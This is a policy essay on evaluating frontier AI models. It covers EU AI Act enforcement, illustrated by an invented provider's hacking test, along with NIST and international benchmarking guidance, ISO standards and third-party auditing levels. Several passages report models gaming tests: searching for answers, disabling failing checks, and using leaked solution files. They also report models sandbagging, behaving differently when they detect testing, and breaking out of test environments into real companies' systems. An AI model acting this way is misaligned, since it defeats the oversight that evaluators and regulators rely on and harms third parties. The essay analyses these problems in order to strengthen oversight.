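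The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
2. Its scores on lightweight benchmarks, covering both general ability and ability relevant to the risk, are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
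3. There is no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies does not need external evaluators for that risk before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. The provider still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks.

If those benchmarks are small, they cannot support the comparison. When both models answer 35% of 200 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about nine points either way, so the new model could still be noticeably better at hacking. Narrowing the margin to two points would take roughly 4,400 questions for each model. The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for such errors, but it doesn't define "negligible" or "sufficiently". Poor elicitation is also a problem, because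 a provider that fails to bring out the new model's ability gets a low score and is rewarded with less scrutiny.

The rule for older models is probably less of a loophole than it looks, although a model released before July 2025 may never have had a full assessment. AI has advanced so quickly that few leading models today would score as low as one from early 2025, so the rule mainly helps the makers of smaller models. The Code also requires any newer reference model to have completed the full assessment itself. This guards against a chain in which each model is slightly more capable than its reference and then becomes the reference for the next. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the testing it skipped.

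### From a test result to a fine

Brannock, an invented provider, has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion and has signed the Code. It ran the same hacking test as before and recorded 70 successes in 200 attempts (35%), below the 40% threshold it had set itself.

In its report to the AI Office, which the Code calls a Model Report, Brannock must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for releasing the model would fail. The report contains all the relevant evaluation results, describes how testers elicited the model's abilities, and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for many more. If the Office considers Brannock to be acting in good faith, Brannock may send the full report up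 to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay.

Brannock can release the model without approval on the day it submits the report, so unless the Office already has concerns, everything that follows happens while customers are using the model.

**Dialogue and the information request.** An official reads the samples and notices that one attempt stopped when the model reached its token limit. The Office first discusses this with Brannock, which replies that its limit is normal for the industry. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, with formal powers for when these aren't enough.

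The Office then uses Article 91, which lets it demand documents and information. Brannock hands over its logs. In them, each attempt is limited to 5 million tokens, and 60 of the 130 failures ended at that limit. Brannock would have risked a fine by withholding the logs or supplying misleading ones.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model itself, either to assess compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office must first consult the Board, on which the member states sit. It may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about internal testing and safeguards. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

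The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask a provider for access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and can set minimum speeds so that the connection is fast enough for testing. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

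Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, uses METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 to illustrate why such access matters. METR warned that its test was not robust to sandbagging and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. A regulator with only an ordinary customer's access would have faced the same limitations.

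In Brannock's case, the Commission appoints an outside expert to run the test. It can appoint a member of the Scientific Panel, choose from a standing list that it draws up after a public call, or go through procurement. To judge independence, it considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, earlier evaluation work for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare their interests, and Brannock may object, giving reasons. The expert tests a version of the model that does not refuse, raises the token limit to 50 million and records 104 successes in 200 attempts, or 52%.

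**Measures.** The score is now well above 40%, the threshold Brannock set for itself. EU law sets no threshold, so a score does not trigger anything automatically. The Commission has to argue that Brannock's justification for release no longer holds.

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure: steps to comply with the Act, steps to reduce a systemic risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. A request to reduce a systemic risk requires an Article 92 evaluation that gave rise to serious and substantiated concern, and the Commission now has one. Brannock might offer to restrict the model to vetted customers. As Christoph explains, the Commission can make such an offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, much as it does in competition cases.

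If Brannock refuses to act, the Commission can open proceedings under Article 101, which could lead to a fine. It sends preliminary findings, and Brannock has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. Brannock can ask for an extension and can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see unredacted versions under strict conditions.

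The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. For Brannock, it is €60 million, and for Alphabet, Google's parent company, it would exceed €9 billion by Christoph's calculation. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules or refusing to cooperate, so it could not fine Brannock merely because its model is good at hacking. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each information request or other investigative step restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

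In an emergency, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding (one that holds on first examination) that the provider broke the Act. Strong evidence that a model is dangerous would not be enough without some evidence of a breach.

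### Criticism of the draft, and the rules on who may evaluate

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation in March 2026, and the final version entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In April, Uuk welcomed the access powers, the logging rule and the interim measures, but criticised much of the rest.

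The main complaint was about the independence of experts. The draft's test of independence covered formal contracts over the previous year, so it could miss research funding, free computing time and seats on advisory boards. The draft also did not require experts to declare conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency bars people employed by drug companies in the past three years from its scientific committees. The European Food Safety Authority asks its experts to declare interests going back five years.

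Uuk did not want rules that strict immediately, because few people can evaluate these models and many of them work for providers. The proposal would have let experts come directly from industry until August 2028, with tighter limits on past ties after that. In both periods, experts would have had to publish their interests and not work for providers for 12 months after an appointment.

The final text meets part of this. Experts must now declare their interests, and the Commission may end an appointment if an expert's independence comes into serious doubt. But the criteria for independence are still only factors for the Commission to consider, and no particular tie disqualifies anyone. The regulation also sets no waiting period, so it would allow an expert to evaluate a provider's model one month and join the company the next. It is stricter about the outside advisers who see confidential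 files on a provider's behalf. For three years after an investigation, they must tell the Commission if they take a job with that provider or a competitor.

Most of Uuk's other requests went unmet. The Commission can still order interim measures only before proceedings open, which makes little sense if a danger emerges halfway through a long case. It does not have to publish even a summary of an evaluation's findings. The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation, gives no specific protection to the identity of a small company that complains about the provider it depends on, and mentions periodic penalties without explaining how the Commission would impose them. Uuk also wanted an explicit right to test models with and without safeguards. The final text does not include one, although access equal to an employee's would probably allow such tests.

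These rules apply to experts whom the Commission appoints, not to the evaluators whom providers hire under Appendix 3. The AI Office is still working out what to expect of those evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited specialists to an online workshop, tentatively on 15 July, about the independence and qualifications such evaluators should have. If the Office publishes criteria based on the results, the Code's requirement that evaluators be "adequately qualified" could become one of its easier requirements to audit.

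### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It also named the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser. The adviser's work includes model testing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had received requests by 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which describes them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The requests covered security,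 independent external testing and monitoring after release, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). Two of these three topics correspond directly to duties on evaluators in the Code, so the Office seems to have started with the parts that are easiest to check.

A harder case arose from evaluation itself in 2026, when several companies' models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Soares describes a cybersecurity test in which a Google Gemini model guessed credentials and entered the systems of three real companies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said on 11 September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating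 OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market.

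The dispute matters for evaluation standards because Appendix 3 calls for strong tools, long runs and few safeguards, which make such tests risky. Its one clause on security during evaluations covers the risks of giving testers deep access to the model. Appendix 4 of the Code calls for sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, but their purpose there is to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. A revised Appendix 3 could usefully specify how to contain a model while testing it.

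Staffing may limit what the Office can do. Before the powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit in 2025.

As far as public reports show, the Commission has not opened an Article 92 evaluation since August, though it could have begun one quietly, since neither the article nor the implementing regulation requires an announcement. Four months is also a short time. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Still, the case for this kind of regulation depends on providers believing that an official may rerun their tests. Without an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission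 cannot use the part of Article 93 that lets it request measures against a systemic risk, though it can still demand compliance or restrict a model's sale.

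## The case for voluntary guidance and consensus standards

Someone has to write the "standardised protocols" that Article 55 of the AI Act calls for. Supporters of voluntary guidance would have public measurement institutes such as NIST start by writing down what careful evaluators already do. Others would try the guidance, and the institutes would revise it based on their feedback. Standards bodies could then turn the parts that worked into formal standards, and legislators could refer to those standards in law.

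Voluntary guidance is attractive mainly because its mistakes do little harm. If an institute recommends a poor method, evaluators can ignore it until the next edition, whereas a poor method written into law binds every provider until the law changes. Evaluators may also talk more freely about tests that went wrong to an institute that cannot fine anyone.

Voluntary guidance can later become mandatory. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary advice for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks, and in 2017 a presidential order required federal agencies to use it. AI law has begun to give voluntary guidance similar routes into regulation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice into their safety frameworks. In the EU code, "best practice"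 currently means whatever providers accept as working best, so published guidance would give the AI Office a firmer standard to hold them to.

Until a law refers to the guidance, though, any provider can ignore it, and the careless ones probably will.

### NIST AI 800-2

The best-known guidance of this kind is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which NIST released as a draft on 30 January 2026. It is for technical staff at third-party evaluators and at companies that develop or use AI, and it covers three stages of a benchmark evaluation.

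In the first stage, the evaluator defines the objective and selects benchmarks that meet it. An evaluator comparing two customer-service models will probably want average scores. One assessing a serious risk may care more about the best or worst the model can do, although the draft calls measuring worst-case behaviour an "emerging" practice.

The second stage covers designing the protocol (the full procedures for running the test), then running the test, tracking results and debugging. The draft gives four principles for the protocol: comparability between models, external validity, cost control and "performance optimization", its term for elicitation. These principles often conflict. For example, identical prompts make models easier to compare, but a prompt that suits one model may bring out much less of another's ability.

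The third stage is analysis and reporting. The draft distinguishes two sources of random variation. A model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and the questions are only a sample of those the evaluator could have asked. Suppose a model solves 35 of 100 questions every time and never solves the other 65. Running the test ten times produces 1,000 results, but the 95% margin of error is still about nine percentage points either way, because there are only 100 questions. NIST covers the statistics in a companion report, AI 800-3.

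Evaluators should also consider releasing results for individual questions, and the draft lists releasing transcripts as another emerging practice. Finally, they should qualify their claims. For example, they could report that "the model broke into 35% of simulated networks that had no security staff", but that result would not support the claim that "the model cannot attack a hospital".

NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. The NIST centre that wrote the draft has since changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that an executive order in September directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST's newest titles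 therefore use "SI" for the same subject.

### What commenters found missing

The most detailed criticism of the draft concerns reliability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers had AI agents attempt each task five times and argue that average accuracy leaves out much of what a user needs to know.

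Two agents can have the same average success rate of 70% but fail in different ways. One may always complete the same 70% of tasks and always fail the rest, in which case a company can avoid giving it the tasks it fails. The other may have a 70% chance of success on every task. It would then succeed five times out of five on a given task only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and nobody could predict which attempt would go wrong.

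The researchers divide reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with reworded instructions and technical faults, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures cause. They compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. They want the final version of AI 800-2 to make reliability an evaluation objective alongside capability and to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement.

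The draft does discuss repeated trials, mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and its introduction acknowledges that many of its practices also suit properties such as robustness. Cost is a fair concern, since running every task five times under each of three wordings would cost fifteen times as much as running it once. Reliability also matters less when a criminal can keep trying until one attempt succeeds than when a company needs an agent to issue refunds correctly every time. Repeated runs still help in both cases, because they also reveal rare successes.

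A second group of critics raised civil rights concerns. The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and 17 other groups asked NIST to make civil rights principles explicit requirements and to encourage benchmarks for particular fields, including housing and lending. Their response, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), also commends NIST's effort to improve the validity and reproducibility of evaluations.

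For example, a hypothetical hiring tool might identify 180 of 200 qualified men and 60 of 100 qualified women. Its success rate would be 90% for men and 60% for women, but 80% overall, which may look good enough. An evaluator who reported only the overall rate would miss the most important result, the gap between men and women.

In NIST's defence, a general guide to benchmarks cannot include a test for every industry, and a voluntary document cannot impose requirements. But NIST could advise evaluators to break results down by group whenever a system makes decisions about people. This would take little effort and fit its existing advice on reporting more than an average.

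*Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known organisation called The Box Commons, points out that evaluation results increasingly feed into certification, legal compliance and insurance. Many of the people who rely on these results therefore have no technical training, and they need to know what a score allows them to conclude.

NIST does not plan to publish these comments, so it may be hard to tell how it weighs them. However, the emails may be subject to public disclosure, and some groups have posted their own comments.

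### The international network's guidance

In December 2025, the NIST centre hosted members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and industry representatives in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations. They reached a preliminary consensus that, according to NIST (2026), reflects much of the centre's own work, including the AI 800-2 draft. The Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as a complement to AI 800-2 that gives third-party evaluators more specific advice.

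The document assumes that evaluators will use existing tests. They begin by writing down why they are running an evaluation and what construct they want to measure. The definition should be precise, acknowledge what it leaves out, and separate any component skills. For example, "hacking ability" might mean finding a weakness, exploiting it, or moving through a network afterwards. A single score would hide the fact that a model could be good at the first and very poor at the third.

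Next, the evaluator surveys the available benchmarks and reads some of the questions. The evaluator should record whether each benchmark measures the construct directly, measures something related, or predicts an outcome of interest, and check that its questions are varied and numerous enough, that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model probably hasn't seen them in training. A quiz on network security, for example, at best measures something related to the ability to break into a network, so the evaluator would need further evidence to connect the two.

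The Network resolves part of the conflict between comparability and elicitation in the protocol. It says that scoring should always be the same for every model. When the purpose is to find out what each model can do at its best, an evaluator may adjust the prompts and settings for each one, recording every change, the reason for it and its effect.

This freedom creates a risk of overfitting. If an evaluator tries thirty prompts on the same set of questions and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck. The Network says that failing to use separate data for tuning and final results is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends keeping two to five items for first experiments, using 70–80% of the items for tuning, and reserving 20–30% for the final test. The evaluator should not look at the reserved items during tuning.

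For the 40 simulated networks in the earlier hacking example, this might mean using two for experiments, 28 for tuning and only ten for the final result. The margin of error, at least ten points either way with all 40, would roughly double. A final test on 40 networks would require about 160 in total, and realistic networks are expensive to build. However, the Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tuning items matters more, so an evaluator with few tasks could reasonably tune on ten and test on 28.

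Much of the remaining advice concerns small settings that can change a score. Two companies may host the same model with different limits on how much text it can read at once, or one may use a compressed version that performs worse. Results vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's answers. Evaluators should record these details, run small trials before the full test, and keep complete logs.

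Evaluators debug the test while it runs. Models sometimes cheat by searching for answers online, disabling a check that their code fails, or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Cutting off unnecessary internet access helps prevent this, and a second AI model can scan transcripts for cheating. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Evaluators should report any sign that a model has detected the test, but the Network warns that a model may do so without mentioning it.

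Evaluators should also compare early results with the provider's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to catch a broken set-up. However, it makes the provider's figures the reference point, and an independent evaluator could be tempted to keep adjusting the test until its results match them.

### What the guidance leaves out

The Network's document excludes a good deal of what regulators need, as the comparison with AI 800-2 shows.

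| What a regulator may need | AI 800-2 (draft) | Network document |
|---|---|---|
| A sound benchmark score | Yes | Yes |
| Analysis and interpretation of the score | Yes, in its third stage | Margins of error, but not interpretation |
| Tests of agents | Yes, if software can score them | No, though many of the practices carry over |
| Tests of safeguards, including red-teaming | No | No |
| Human uplift studies | No | No |
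| Propensity tests | Not the focus, though many practices apply | No |
| The level of risk that is acceptable | No | No |

The Network's document does not cover most of the hacking example. The example tests an agent, and the Network leaves agent testing to other guidance. A separate test of the model's refusals would be a test of safeguards, and deciding whether 35% is reassuring when the threshold is 40% is interpretation. The document would help a provider avoid many mistakes in running the test, but it would not help the AI Office decide what to do with the result.

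Some of the gaps are closing. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift, with comments open until 22 February 2027. The Network plans to cover agents next. But NIST's drafts on benchmarks and uplift came ten months apart, and at that pace the full set would take years.

Advice that the French evaluation institute INESIA published alongside the Network's document may be more useful to a regulator. According to UK AISI, INESIA recommends that evaluators with limited resources first establish which decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. An evaluator who followed this advice would know before the test began whether scoring 45% rather than 35% would affect the decision. The Network does not say which of its many recommendations an evaluator with limited resources should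 drop first, and regulators may face the same question when a small company says it cannot afford to follow them all.

### From a "zero draft" to an international standard

Guidance from an institute becomes a consensus standard only when a standards body takes it up. NIST is trying to speed up this process with "zero drafts", which it writes with public input and then offers to a standards body as a starting point. NIST chose AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation as one of the first two topics and asked for comments on an outline by 12 September 2025.

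NIST has outlined an overarching framework that it intends to fit with existing and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. Organisations would define their objectives, derive requirements from them, and then choose methods, taking into account that some properties are testable in theory but not in practice. This is sensible advice, but two evaluators could follow it faithfully and still design very different tests of the same model.

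A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), presents this flexibility as an advantage. It sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment suited to an organisation's own needs. A hospital could use it to design a test for a medical chatbot, and a bank could use it for a lending tool. But a regulator comparing models from five providers would learn little from five assessments built this way.

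A zero draft also shortens only the beginning of the process. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, SC 42, works through proposals, working drafts and committee drafts before national members vote on the text. At the main ballot for an international standard, two-thirds of participating members must approve the text, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. ISO says the whole process usually takes about three years.

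The rules also affect the text's content. ISO defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. If a group of companies objects to a demanding clause for long enough, even without a majority, the committee therefore has a strong incentive to replace a number with "appropriate" or "shall" with "should". A clause like the earlier one on doubling the token limit would be easy to weaken this way.

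Part 2 of SC 42's AI testing series, 42119, is a technical specification published in 2025 that explains how to apply general software-testing standards to AI systems. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, and they need less support than a full international standard. The committee has also taken up parts on red-teaming and on the quality of systems that generate text from prompts. These are closer to what a regulator of advanced models needs, but general testing standards tend to describe how to plan and document a test, and rarely specify how many attempts are enough to rule out a dangerous ability.

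The European work has been slower than its sponsors wanted. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures, including small drafting groups for the most delayed texts and permission to skip the final vote if an earlier one was favourable. On 30 October 2025 a draft on quality management became the first to reach public enquiry. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

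In any case, those standards would not have settled how to evaluate the most capable models. The 2023 request concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, not the general-purpose models that Article 55 covers.

Supporters of this approach can point to the institutes when critics call it slow. NIST allowed 60 days for comments on AI 800-2, and the Network finished its document about seven months after the meeting in San Diego. Regulators could use such guidance now and replace it when formal standards arrive. That seems reasonable, but the institutes are faster partly because they don't have to win over everyone who objects.

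Moving the work to an institute doesn't remove industry influence either. Large companies can afford to send staff to committee meetings for years, which few civil rights groups can do, and open comment periods only partly correct for this. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, and says its duties include helping to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The body that drafts good practice for evaluators therefore also has a mandate to resist foreign rules, probably including the EU's. Its advice on sample sizes may still be sound, but the AI Office should be cautious about adopting its documents wholesale.

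NIST's partners have shifted their priorities too. The National (2026) reports that NIST's AI Safety Consortium, set up under the Biden administration, has dropped "safety" from its name and will focus on innovation and adoption. Its six task groups will still work on measurement and evaluation. Better measurement helps with both safety and adoption, but a group that wants to speed up adoption may measure different things first.

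### A common test run by a public body

Even under a detailed standard, each provider runs its own test. A public body could instead give every model the same test and keep the questions secret until the test. This would make scores easier to compare, prevent providers from choosing benchmarks that favor their models, and make it harder to train a model on the answers.

NIST has long tested face recognition software. Developers submit their software voluntarily, and NIST runs it on images they have not seen. In December 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many wrongly matched two different people far more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often. This voluntary testing produced the kind of evidence that the civil rights coalition now wants from AI evaluations.

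In July 2026 NIST launched a similar programme for AI models, called the AI Technology Evaluation. NIST will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). The first subjects are large vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A good test of how well a model interprets images would help a company choose a product, but it would show much less about whether the model could help someone attack a hospital's network.

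An earlier NIST pilot, ARIA, tried to measure more than accuracy by combining model tests, red-teaming and trials with ordinary users. Turning such different evidence into a score was difficult. In its report on the pilot, NIST planned further work on how to weight the parts, how to carry uncertainty through to the final result, and how to summarise mixed kinds of data.

Scale AI, a private company, developed a benchmark closer to regulators' concerns. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, which Scale released in October to help government agencies assess the risks of models in chemistry. The partnership gives NIST access to skills it may not have in-house. It also raises the question of independence again, since Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025.

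The usual objection to shared tests is that the questions leak. Keeping them secret prevents this only until the first run, because a model has to receive the questions to answer them. If the model runs on the provider's computers, the provider may keep a copy of every question, and it could then hire experts to write answers and train the next model on them. The Commission can require a provider to stop logging the questions, but NIST's centre relies on voluntary agreements with developers, so it would have to negotiate the same protection or obtain a copy of the model and run it on its own computers.

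Shared tests also saturate, meaning the best models score so highly that the test no longer separates them. On a test of 200 questions, scores of 97% and 98% differ by two questions, while the margin of error on the difference is about three points either way. Harder questions would fix this, but they bring back the problem of comparing models across years. School examiners solve that problem by repeating some questions in consecutive editions, which lets them put both sets of scores on one scale, but for AI models the repeated questions would be the ones most likely to have leaked.

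A uniform test may also underestimate some models' abilities, which is a much more serious problem when testing for dangerous abilities than when ranking products. To reduce this risk, the public body could apply the Network's distinction by fixing the questions and scoring while letting testers use separate practice questions to adapt the prompts and tools to each model.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test for errors. Princeton University researchers found that wrong answer keys in a public benchmark for customer-service agents had made agents look overconfident. When they removed the faulty tasks, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. With blind data, the body that made such mistakes would mostly have to find them itself. NIST lists how releasing benchmarks affects future testing as an open question. Publishing retired questions would let outsiders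 check most tests, but even old questions about chemical weapons may be too dangerous to release.

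## The case for standards on auditors and reporting

A taskforce would revise its test standards often to keep up with changing models. Alternatively, it could leave test methods unspecified and set rules for evaluators, covering who qualifies, who pays them, how much of the company they can see, and what they must disclose. Qualified evaluators would then choose the tests.

Rules on auditors and reporting should last longer than rules on specific tests. Evaluators will probably use different benchmarks next year, but readers will still want to know who paid for the results. Who does the checking can also matter more than how detailed the test standard is. Aviation had plenty of technical standards before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But the US regulator had delegated so much of the checking that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself.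 *Frontier AI Auditing* cites internal surveys in which 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the fullest statement of this view. Its 48 authors, led by Miles Brundage of the AI auditing institute AVERI, do not all endorse every claim. One of them, Patricia Paskov, had earlier proposed the EU taskforce, so at least some people see the two ideas as compatible.

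The proposal defines an audit as verifying a company's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, such as laws, industry best practice and the company's own policies. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification alone would be too easy to pass, because a company could claim only that it had thought about safety before releasing its model.

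The auditor examines the whole company. Suppose an auditor tests the public chatbot of Brannock, the invented provider, and correctly finds that it refuses to help with hacking. That finding could still give a false picture of Brannock:

- Brannock may be running a more dangerous model internally.
- A week after the audit, it may give the chatbot new tools or relax a filter.
- The chatbot may refuse a whole attack but help with each harmless-looking step in a separate conversation.
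- Thieves may copy the model's weights and run it without any safeguards.

The proposal calls these mistakes "abstraction errors". To avoid them, auditors would also read internal records and interview staff to learn how the company uses its computing hardware and makes decisions.

No audit can check everything, so the proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

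| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; safeguards off, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
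| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and relevant communications | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company complied, even allowing for attempts to evade the rules | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

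The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels were not feasible in January 2026, though the proposal suggests AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 with enough investment.

One of the first AAL-1 audits was METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. METR also read an unredacted version of a related safety document, so it could tell the public whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. Readers of a published report cannot judge this for themselves, which is a good argument for having auditors.

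The levels would help an official decide how much to trust a result. But the two lower levels depend largely on the company being honest. They can catch carelessness, and AAL-2 can catch a company that reports only its favourable results, but neither is likely to uncover a determined fraud. The costs are trivial for OpenAI or Google but might lead a small start-up to abandon a product.

### What auditors would need as evidence

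Auditors would apply criteria fixed in advance. Where possible, they would register their questions, metrics and definitions of success before seeing any results, so that they could not adjust the test to fit them. They would also check that the version of the system they tested matched the one in use, and document their work well enough for a second auditor to repeat it.

Several rules would limit the company's influence. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor would keep a record of its objections. The company could not keep the test questions or train on them without the auditor's consent, and the auditor could plant distinctive "canary" data among the questions to detect violations. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would infer that the missing evidence was unfavorable, as financial auditors do.

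Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that a system that passed an audit last month may behave differently today. Under the proposal, each audit conclusion would list the model version and safeguards it depends on, and would lapse if either changed materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

A standard for auditors should cover their security as well as their independence, because deep access creates risks. Evaluators who hold a copy of a model or its internal documents are another target for thieves. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* offers a matrix for weighing each kind of access against its risks. Tests can also go wrong. After incidents during outside cyber evaluations of its models, OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and when evaluators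 should stop a test.

The larger difficulty is that, as *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges, there are no generally accepted auditing criteria for these systems that are detailed enough to use. Auditors, companies, regulators and standards bodies would have to write them, so this approach would still require much of the work it was meant to avoid.

### The financial-auditing model and where it fails

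A company listed on a US stock exchange prepares its own accounts, and an independent firm audits them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for the accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors, inspects their work and can punish bad practice.

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could therefore end up auditing work it had helped design, and had a strong incentive to keep Enron happy.

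In the AI version, the system card a developer publishes about a model would correspond to a company's accounts, and safeguards and security measures would correspond to its internal financial controls. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would accredit audit firms and inspect their work, perhaps by having a second team repeat an audit with the same access. As a private body, it could pay staff more than a government agency could. Governments would have final approval of its standards, and several might share the power to appoint and remove its board. Many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

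The comparison is weakest on what the auditors check. Financial auditors work from agreed definitions of revenue, debt and profit. AI has no equivalent, so an AI version of the PCAOB would supervise auditors before anyone had written most of the rules they would apply. An auditor might confirm that Brannock followed its safety policy to the letter even if the policy itself was weak.

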